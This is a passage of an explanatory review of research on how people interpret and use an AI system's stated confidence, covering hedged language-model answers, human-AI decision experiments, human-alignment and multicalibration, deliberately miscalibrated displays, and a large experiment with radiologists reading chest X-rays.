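| AUC of the model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were too confident in the answers and could barely tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Their overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions, since the researchers included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so someone used to its normal performance would expect too much. But such high expectations don't explain the low AUCs, because expecting too much of every answer wouldn't affect how readers ranked them.

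Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not improve their judgment. In a second experiment, some answers came with a full explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words, and others with only an introductory phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is." The average AUC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the short ones. A small study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found a similar pattern when 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

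The "matched wording" rows give the results when the text reflected the model's confidence. The second experiment used "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" versions of the answers regardless of how confident the model was. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses to versions that matched its confidence. For example, "not sure" matched any confidence up to 65% for GPT-3.5. They chose these cut-offs to give good results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But the average result for GPT-3.5 across all the cut-offs they tried, an ECE of 20.3 points and an AUC of 0.65, was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

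Better judgments of the model didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice tasks, participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording didn't make these more accurate. Most people knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they doubted. When they did overrule the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing when to doubt an answer would be more useful to someone who could look it up or ask an expert. (People who have useful knowledge of their own face a different problem, which is how to combine it with the AI's confidence.)

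### Hedges in newer models and other languages

The matched wording worked because readers understood that "not sure" meant less confidence than "sure". Language models don't use such phrases reliably on their own. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) traced models' overconfident language to training on human feedback, because raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found overconfident wording in all five languages tested, although the models hedged more in Japanese than in English.

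Models and people may also attach different numbers to the same phrase. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 probability phrases. The models ranked the phrases much as people do, but gave them higher probabilities. If a model attaches the same numbers to these phrases when it writes, people will read its phrases as meaning lower probabilities than the model gives them. That would partly offset the model's tendency to sound too sure, but the two errors can't be relied on to cancel.

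Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed to be in 560 hedged answers, 80 per language. Each person gave a lowest and a highest probability. The average range was more than 20 points wide in every language, for example 34% to 60% in Japanese and 47% to 69% in Italian. A reader whose decision threshold falls inside that range can't tell from the answer's wording whether to act.

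The speakers' readings also didn't match the confidence of the 23 small and medium-sized models in the study. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities were better calibrated than their hedges, and the percentages they stated when asked were even worse calibrated than the hedges. On open-ended questions, the hedges were better calibrated than the internal probabilities, but both were very poor, with ECEs of 49 and 54 points.

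Some differences between languages may come from the phrases themselves, because another AI model wrote them separately in each language and native speakers didn't check most of them first. The study probably understates how much readers of the same language disagree, because Terranova and colleagues excluded anyone whose lowest estimate for a high-certainty phrase was under 40%, or whose highest estimate for a low-certainty phrase was over 60%. This removed careless participants, including three of the ten Hindi speakers, but would also have removed anyone who sincerely read the phrases that way.

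## Experiments on people deciding with an AI's confidence in view

The best-response theorem doesn't cover a doctor who has to combine an AI's probability with their own opinion. Researchers typically test whether seeing the AI's confidence helps people do this by asking them to answer a question alone, showing them the AI's answer and confidence, and letting them change their answers.

A person's final answers can be better than their first answers, or better than what either the person or the AI would achieve alone. The first standard is much easier to meet, because copying a more accurate AI is enough.

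### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions and, after each one, could switch to a model's prediction. Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was correct on similar people, such as 8 times out of 10.

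People who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it trusted the model about equally at every level. Seeing the confidence did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate, but with only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for people and for the model. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already. The model was right in 75% of cases and people alone in 65%, and people were less accurate on average at every level of the model's confidence, even the lowest. Someone who knew only the model's confidence would have done best to follow it every time, so learning to distrust it at low confidence couldn't help.

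A later experiment suggests that people also don't use all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People working alone got 24.6% right. With the AI's answer they got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. They scored highest when they also saw the AI's probability for each option, but with 20 people per group the differences between displays were not significant. A simple rule that accepted the AI's answer if its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's, would have scored 69.5%. The researchers devised this rule after the experiment, so it might do worse on new puzzles.

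On logic questions from a law school admission test, showing probabilities didn't help: people scored 47.0% with them and 48.5% when shown only the AI's answer. Explanations written by a language model raised the score to 72.5%, and were the only display in either task with which people clearly outperformed the AI working alone. Readers can check a logical argument step by step, which they can't do with a percentage.

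These results fit the wider literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. Whether the AI showed its confidence made no significant difference. The experiments that showed confidence also differed from the others in other ways, so a particular display could still help in a particular task.

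### An AI that overstates its confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried adjusting the AI's displayed confidence to suit how people take advice. The four tasks were dating a painting, recognising a city from a photo, spotting sarcasm in an online comment and guessing someone's income. People marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then move their own. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

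People changed their response only about half the time, so the researchers modelled advice-taking in two stages. One small neural network predicted whether a person would change their response, based on their confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the person and the AI agreed, and characteristics such as age and sex. A second network predicted how large the change would be among those who made one.

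Next, they put an adjustable formula between the AI and the simulated person. If the AI gives an answer a probability p, let A be its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The display shows

1 / (1 + e^(−s(α|A| + β))),

where s is 1 if A is positive and −1 if it is negative. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the probability unchanged. A higher α stretches the AI's confidence, and a higher β sets a minimum level for it. With both at 1, the display turns 60% into 80% and 40% into 20%. It never changes which answer the AI favours. The researchers then searched for the values that gave the simulated people the best final answers. The resulting β was large, so even hesitant advice looked fairly confident.

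The researchers compared the altered display with the original by randomly assigning 50 new American participants per task to one or the other. Final answers were more accurate with the altered display in nearly all tasks. When the researchers repeated two tasks in Britain, the altered display raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

The AI was more accurate than people in all four tasks, which probably explains much of the benefit of overstating its confidence. In the paintings task, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone. If people give too little weight to a more accurate adviser, almost anything that makes the adviser more persuasive will help. People's accuracy and confidence rose most in the two tasks where the AI was most accurate. The experiment doesn't show that overstatement would help people who know more than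 the AI, and Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts.

### When calibrated confidence leaves no simple rule

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even people who use confidence sensibly can make bad decisions with a calibrated AI. They assume that a rational person's decisions are monotone in both the AI's confidence and their own. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient at given levels of AI confidence and personal suspicion would also treat the patient if either level were higher.

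Their smallest example has six groups of equal size, say 100 patients each. The table shows what share of each group is ill.

| Doctor's suspicion | AI's forecast is 30% | AI's forecast is 40% | AI's forecast is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 10% | 70% | no patients |
| High | 70% | 10% | 70% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated because the average in each column matches its forecast. The doctor's suspicion is also informative. When it is low, 10% of patients are ill, compared with 40% when it is medium and 50% when it is high.

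With a threshold of 50%, a needless treatment does as much harm as a needed one does good. The best policy is to treat the three groups in which 70% are ill, which gives 210 needed treatments and 90 needless ones, a net gain of 120. But no monotone rule allows this, because among patients with a 40% forecast it means treating those the doctor moderately suspects of being ill and not those the doctor strongly suspects. The best monotone rules gain only 40, which the doctor could get by ignoring their own opinion and treating everyone with a 70% forecast.

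The problem arises because a calibrated forecast matches the risk on average across the patients who receive it, whatever the doctor suspects about each one. Among patients about whom the doctor is equally suspicious, those with higher forecasts can be at lower risk. This can happen even if the AI's forecast is exactly right given all its data, because the doctor's suspicion also depends on information the AI doesn't have. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

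### Aligning the AI with the person's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition that rules these cases out, which they call human-alignment. Let P(h, b) be the share of cases in which the event happens when the person's confidence is h and the AI's is b. The AI is perfectly aligned if

P(h, b) ≤ P(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Under this condition, if both the person and the AI are at least as confident about one group as about another, the event must be at least as common in the first group. The bottom row of the table breaks this condition, because the share of ill patients drops from 70% to 10% as the forecast rises from 30% to 40%.

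If the condition holds, some monotone rule is the best rule of any kind. Real data will contain exceptions. If none of them is larger than α, after setting aside at most a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence, some monotone rule loses at most α × (C_FN + 1.5 × C_FP) per case compared with the best rule. Here C_FN is the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, both measured relative to the right decision. If a miss costs 9, a false alarm costs 1 and α is 2 percentage points, the limit is 0.21 per case.

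Alignment depends only on the order of the AI's forecasts, so exaggerating them all without changing their order doesn't affect alignment. However, someone who takes the exaggerated numbers literally may use the wrong threshold.

A developer can achieve both alignment and calibration through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's forecasts within each group of cases where the person has the same level of confidence. If the forecasts are accurate within every group, a 40% forecast means a 40% risk whatever the doctor thinks, and a higher forecast always means a higher risk. If they can be off by up to α/2 within a group, the event may be more common at the lower of two forecasts than at the higher one, but by no more than α, because each forecast is off by at most α/2. The groups don't overlap, so the developer can recalibrate the AI separately for each one.

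In the example, the corrected AI would give a highly suspicious doctor a forecast of 70% where it used to give 30%, and 10% where it used to give 40%. A doctor who then treated every patient with a forecast above 50% would get the full gain of 120. But the doctor has to state their suspicion before seeing the forecast and understand that the forecast already takes it into account. If they adjusted for it again, they would count it twice.

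For evidence from real decisions, the researchers analysed 15,063 answers from 471 people on Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks. The AI's alignment with people's confidence was closest in the city task, which was also the only task in which people who had seen the AI's advice achieved a higher AUC than the AI alone. With only four tasks of about 32 questions each, the difference could have many other causes, and the researchers advise caution.

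### A card game with adjustable alignment

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment that varied alignment directly. In it, 401 people played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and gave their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. For any given AI probability, half of the piles had more red cards than that probability implied and half had fewer, so the AI was calibrated by design.

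The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's forecast implied, and too many when it had fewer. The largest exception to alignment was 20 percentage points in this group, compared with 6 points in a group that saw a fair sample.

People in the better-aligned groups corrected a wrong first guess about which colour was more common in the pile at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the least aligned group. When their first guess was right, their final answer was right 1 or 2 percentage points less often than in the least aligned group.

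The 15-point difference probably overstates the effect of alignment, because the biased sample also changed what people knew. In the least aligned group, the sample moved people's guesses closer to the AI's forecast, so people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, which the AI couldn't correct. The best possible monotone rule also scored almost the same in every group, so the limit identified by the theory can't explain such a large difference.

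A fourth group, which provides a cleaner test, saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's probabilities to players' confidence, using data from 302 other people. This raised the share of correct final guesses by about 2 percentage points, both when the first guess was right and when it was wrong, although the evidence for the second gain was weak. An appendix to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's preprint reports that the AI's ECE was nearly the same in both groups, at 3.6 and 3.3 points, so ordinary calibration can't account for the improvement. The researchers achieved this small gain without misstating the AI's confidence.

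### Learning how far to trust the AI

People who use the same AI repeatedly can also learn from experience when to trust it. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) calculate how much easier alignment makes this. Suppose a person has 4 levels of confidence and the AI can display 100 different values. Without alignment, the person might have to learn the right decision for each of the 400 combinations separately. With perfect alignment, they only have to learn 4 cut-offs for the AI's confidence, one for each level of their own.

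The researchers measure regret, the total payoff a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. In the worst case, regret without alignment grows at least in proportion to √(4 × 100 × T). With perfect alignment, an algorithm can keep it to around √(4 × T × log T), a tenfold reduction if we ignore the logarithm and constant factors. On data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, where alignment was imperfect, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that didn't.

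All of this assumes the learner finds out what would have happened under either decision. An investor can follow the price of a share they didn't buy, but a doctor who treats a patient often can't tell whether the patient would have recovered without treatment.

Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how well people learn in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people 50 short animations of coloured dots, each followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had more dots and its confidence in that judgment. People judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. Each animation contained equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only clue to whether it was right. The AI was right half the time.

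| AI's confidence | Best rule | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overstated | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Understated | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People adapted to overstated and understated confidence about as well as to the standard kind. Reversed confidence was much harder to adapt to. In that group, 44% of people still got 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials right, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Most people started by assuming higher confidence meant a better answer, and many never gave up that assumption.

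These results suggest that the benefit of an exaggerated display could wear off. Vodrahalli and colleagues never told participants which of their answers were right, so people could not learn to discount the AI's confidence. Constant exaggeration is also less harmful if users get quick feedback. But the dot task was simpler than most real decisions, because people had no knowledge of their own to combine with the AI's.

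### Confidence that rubs off

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people each make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated overall.

The gap between people's average self-confidence and the AI's narrowed while they worked with it, and was still narrower than at the start after the AI was removed. Their accuracy stayed at about 64%, so anyone who became as confident as the AI would be overconfident by about 16 percentage points. Among people who learned the right answer after each question, the gap in the last stage was no longer significantly smaller than in the first. Every participant worked with the AI in the middle stage, so the experiment can't fully separate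 the AI's influence from the effect of practice.

If people pick up an AI's level of confidence, a cautious AI might make overconfident people more realistic. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the source of the imaginary blood-cell systems described earlier, tests this in a preregistered experiment with 300 novices. They estimated the probability that white blood cells shown in images were cancerous. In the first phase, they made 100 judgments and learned the true answer after each one. In the second, they made 100 more and saw the output of an AI that was about 94% accurate after each one. In the last phase, they judged new cells with no help or feedback, and their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score.

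The AI was equally accurate for every group, but the groups saw different displays. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious because it was trained on people's probability judgments. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for most cells. A third saw only "cancer" or "not cancer". The table reports the calibration error from the Brier score, so lower is better.

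| Display | AI's calibration error | People's error before seeing the AI | People's error afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | About the same |
| Categories only | Not applicable | 0.067 | About the same |

Only the badly calibrated display improved people's calibration, by the equivalent of reducing a typical error from about 25 percentage points to 20. At first, people gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% in nearly half of their answers, although they classified only about 70% of cells correctly. The recalibrated AI was a poor example for them to follow, because it was accurate enough to justify its extreme probabilities and they weren't.

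People who saw the cautious display learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells were hard to judge. Their accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the other two groups, which is not a meaningful difference. The last phase took place in the same session, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts. It also tested people working alone. A display that teaches caution might make their decisions worse while the AI is available, if it leads them to ignore good advice.

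### Showing a list instead of a number

Another approach is to replace the percentage with a prediction set, a list of possible answers that includes the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The list for a photo might be only "fox" when the AI's confidence is high, and "fox, coyote, wolf" when it is lower. A longer list indicates more uncertainty, and it also shows people which alternatives to consider.

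The evidence on these sets is mixed. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues report a preregistered trial in which people answered more accurately when shown sets that grew with the AI's uncertainty than when shown fixed-size sets with the same coverage. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compares such sets with the AI's single best guess and with a fixed number of top guesses. For easy images, the sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. They had some advantage for images unlike those the AI was trained on, especially when the sets were small.

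Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez went further in a 2024 study with 2,751 people, requiring some of them to choose an answer from the set. These people did better than those who could choose any answer. The requirement resembles the simple rule in Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, which would also have raised accuracy by overruling some people's choices. But when the set leaves out the right answer, even someone who knows it has to give a wrong one.

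### Is it acceptable to misstate an AI's confidence?

An exaggerated display misleads anyone who takes the number literally, as do the rain forecasts corrected with prospect theory. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept this and don't recommend their display for practical use. They compare it to a nudge that helps people understand what a probability means. A defender of the display could add that an unaltered number also misleads people, in a sense, if they predictably give it too little weight.

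This defence is weak because of the practical risks. The altered display worked for a particular mix of people and tasks where the AI was usually the better judge. If a hospital used the same formula with specialists who knew more than the AI, the formula would push them towards the AI's mistakes. It did transfer from American to British participants, but both groups did the same tasks with the same advice.

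*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* usefully distinguishes a forecast from a teaching aid. It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available, openly labelling any altered version, and stating that version's purpose. For example, a training program could tell students that it is showing them a cautious version of the AI's probabilities. It is an open question whether the cautious version would still improve students' calibration if they knew about the change.

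### Accuracy and payoff

Most of these experiments scored people on how often they were right, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Zhang and colleagues paid people 5 cents for a right answer and took away 2 cents for a wrong one, whichever mistake they made, so the best strategy was still to choose the more likely answer. In the card game, people gained a point for a right guess and lost one for a wrong guess. The theory of alignment allows for one kind of error being worse than the other, but the game didn't test that part of it.

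A display that improves accuracy can make decisions worse if the costs are unequal. In the earlier example, a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, so a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 10%. Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula, with α and β both set to 1, would display a calibrated risk of 20% as about 8%, and a doctor who trusted the display would not treat these patients. Per 100 patients, correct decisions would rise from 20 to 80, because most of them are healthy, but the total cost would rise from 80 to 180. The formula keeps every forecast on the same side of 50%, so it is sure to preserve the right decision only for people whose threshold is 50%. Its designers note that they could choose α and β to suit other costs, but they would need to know those costs in advance.

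Cautious displays can cause the opposite mistake. If an AI showed a real risk of 4% as 15%, the same doctor would treat patients who should not be treated. Prediction sets have a different problem, which is that they don't show how likely each answer is. The risk of cancer could be above 10% even when the set contains only "benign", and when it contains both "benign" and "malignant", the doctor can't tell from the set whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

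## An experiment with 227 radiologists

Most of the people in those experiments were novices who had little to add to the AI's advice. Radiologists have years of training and often know why the patient came to hospital, so they might improve on an AI's probability. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

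### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings. The first is airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs that might be fluid, pus or blood. The second is abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

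Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists also saw an AI's probability for each finding and whether they saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), which made four conditions. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

The researchers ordered the cases in three ways.

| Radiologists | Patients each | Order |
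|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | A different 15 patients in each condition |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

The first order left radiologists no chance to remember a case, but it can't show how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient. The second order can, and the radiologists' answers showed no sign that they remembered the AI's predictions from earlier sessions. The third order rules out memories of those predictions, but it mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look.

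Some of the radiologists, chosen at random, could win $120, and a lower average squared error gave them a higher chance of winning. This bonus made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Many of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai as the standard. The panel saw the X-rays and the clinical histories. A finding counted as present if the average of the panel's probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel.

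### Were the AI's probabilities calibrated?

Agarwal and colleagues don't report how well calibrated the AI's displayed probabilities were. They checked whether miscalibration in the radiologists' own probabilities affected the results, but they don't describe a similar check for the AI's probabilities.

The AI's probabilities may well have been too high. They averaged about 31% in the first group, but the panel identified the two main findings in only 14.7% of cases. The paper doesn't specify which findings the 31% covers, but the panel's highest rate for any group of findings was 19.4%, for X-rays with any abnormality.

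The experiment is therefore not a clean test of calibrated probabilities. It does test a problem that calibration alone can't solve, since the best-response theorem assumes the decision-maker knows nothing except the AI's probability.

### A better adviser that didn't help on average

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's reached 0.88, so the radiologists had some useful information that the AI lacked.

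The next table shows the average effects of the AI and the clinical history. Error is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which counts as 0% or 100%.

| | X-ray only | Change with AI | Change with clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability (points) | 21.2 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Error (points) | 22.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Time per patient (seconds) | 154 | +6 | +8 |

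Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates almost a fifth of the way towards them, but got no closer to the panel's estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect on error runs from a decrease of about 0.5 points to an increase of about 1.1.

Clinical history reduced error by 4%. Part of this reduction may be because the panel had read the same histories. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average opinion of participants who saw only the X-ray, history no longer reduced error.

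The AI's average effect was near zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, seeing that probability brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. Seeing a mid-range probability increased their error and led to more wrong follow-up decisions. Too few cases had probabilities above 80% to judge the effect there. The AI also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, and hurt those who would have been confident that a finding was absent.

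The study's measure of error may exaggerate the harm. Suppose a finding is present in 20% of a group of patients. A radiologist who correctly gives each patient a 20% probability has an average error of 32 percentage points, but one who wrongly gives them all 0% has an average error of 20. An AI that made radiologists more realistic about their uncertainty could therefore seem to make them worse. Counting wrong decisions doesn't fully solve this, because a missed finding and a needless follow-up count equally.

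### Counting the same evidence twice

To explain the results, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how people update a probability. It works with odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more common that evidence is among patients with the finding than among those without it. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. In logarithms, the model is

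log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds),

where b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d the weight on the radiologist's own. Both should be 1.

A radiologist can go wrong by using the wrong weights, or by ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist notices a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1, so the probability is now 50%. The AI then reports a high probability because of the same shadow. This adds no evidence, so the probability is still 50%. But a radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion multiplies the odds by 9 again and gets 90%. If their decision threshold is 60%, seeing the AI's prediction leads them to treat a patient they would correctly have left untreated.

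Ignoring overlap can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 60% likely, and a calibrated AI reports 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will go above 60%. But if the AI usually gives much more than 30% to X-rays that look this suspicious, the 30% is a reason to go below 60%. Calibration doesn't prevent this error, because the 30% is an average over many patients whose X-rays look less suspicious to a radiologist.

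Underweighting the AI can't cause this kind of harm by itself, provided the radiologist gives their own evidence its proper weight. If the AI's evidence is new, a radiologist who underweights it moves their probability estimate in the right direction but not far enough. If the estimate still crosses their decision threshold, the full update would have crossed it too, so they are right to change their decision. If it doesn't, they may miss a benefit, but they make the same decision as they would have without the AI. For example, if new evidence should take a radiologist from 50% to 90% but they only go to 64%, they correctly change their decision with a threshold of 60% and are no worse off than before with a threshold of 80%.

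*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also concludes, from a separate theoretical analysis, that an informative AI can make decisions worse if people neglect the overlap between its information and their own evidence.

### How well the model fits

The version of the model that best fits the radiologists' answers assumes they ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, and puts weights of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own evidence. With these weights, the radiologist who sees the shadow and then the AI's report would go from 50% to 64% instead of 90%. Underweighting reduces the harm from double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

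The researchers also used the model to sort cases by how ignoring overlap should affect a radiologist's response to the AI.

| Predicted response to the AI | Share of cases | Observed change in error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 |
| Right direction, but too far if given full weight | 52% | +3.2 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost cancel. A radiologist who only underweighted the AI should have improved in all three rows.

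The evidence that radiologists underweight the AI relative to themselves is weaker than it looks. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for miscalibration, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. The version that ignores overlap still fit the data best.

The AI's possible miscalibration also complicates the explanation. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although they should have lowered them. They may have neglected the overlap between the AI's information and their own, or they may have trusted AI probabilities that were too high. The paper doesn't report a test that separates these two causes.

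In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information people see), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) question the form of Agarwal and colleagues' model. They asked 377 Americans to judge whether people in photos were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Participants changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI disagreed. A model like Agarwal and colleagues' predicts smaller changes in such cases, and two rival models fitted better. But this AI gave only the answers "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", so people may respond differently to a probability.

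### Who should read each X-ray?

If radiologists often combine the evidence badly, a hospital could decide case by case whether to use the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. Agarwal and colleagues compared these three options and chose between them based on the AI's probability, the harm from errors and about $10 for a radiologist's time. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm is typically half as bad as a miss, which implies a decision threshold of about 33%.

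For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should be involved in more cases, but never in more than about 51%, and in most of those they should not see the AI's probability. Sending the other 49% to the AI would reduce the harm from errors and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to show them the AI's probability in 79% of cases when a miss costs $10,000.

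When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist using it did, and showing the radiologist its probability didn't save time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its probability. This comparison uses the radiologists' measured performance, so it doesn't depend on having the right model of how they update their beliefs. It also weights misses more heavily than false alarms, which avoids the problem with the simpler measures of error.

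But a hospital would find this policy hard to apply because the analysis considers one finding at a time. If the AI handles opacity but a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib, the hospital saves little time. Radiologists who know that the AI passes on only its uncertain cases might also read those cases differently.

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who collaborated on the project, gives a reason to keep people involved. In a hypothetical example in Knowable Magazine, an AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, including some that the AI misses. If their misses were unrelated, only 0.5% of nodules would escape both. This is a good argument for having both examine the image, but not for showing the radiologist the AI's answer first. A hospital could collect the two opinions separately and combine them with a formula, as in the calculation that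 gave an AUC of 0.88. Radiologists might then change what they report to influence the result, a possibility the experiment didn't test.

### How far the results extend

The AI's advantage depends heavily on using the panel as the standard. If the standard is the average opinion of other participants who saw the X-ray and clinical history, the AI does better than only 43% of radiologists. It does better than 48% if those participants saw only the X-ray, and 61% if the comparison includes only cases on which the panel clearly leaned one way. The finding that the AI didn't help depends less on the standard. Its average effect on error ranged from a reduction of 0.6 points to an increase of 1.9 under the alternative standards.

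CheXpert dates from 2019 and shrinks each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels. A newer system might be more accurate and could read the clinical history, which would remove part of the radiologists' advantage. That wouldn't necessarily make people and AI work better together. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that the value of assistance depends on the AI's accuracy, how much it overlaps with people, and how people use its advice. It compared two language models, and the more capable one overlapped less with people but did better alone than when people used its advice.

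No patient's care depended on the answers, so the participants might have been less careful than usual. But they disagreed with the panel about as often as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays did. The participants' lack of practice with this AI is a bigger concern. They had instructions, a video and 50 example predictions, whereas a hospital radiologist might use the same system for years.

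### Other studies of radiologists

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how the effect of AI assistance varied among 140 participants from the same experiment. Neither years of experience nor skill without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. The AI's mistakes mattered more, because inaccurate predictions made radiologists perform worse.

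In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analyzed all 227 radiologists and 15 findings and found that accuracy rose slightly, from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error in every 190 judgments. This doesn't contradict the main result, because Martin counted only whether a probability fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's, and many of the 15 findings were rare. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI, but this link was no longer significant when Martin measured miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE).

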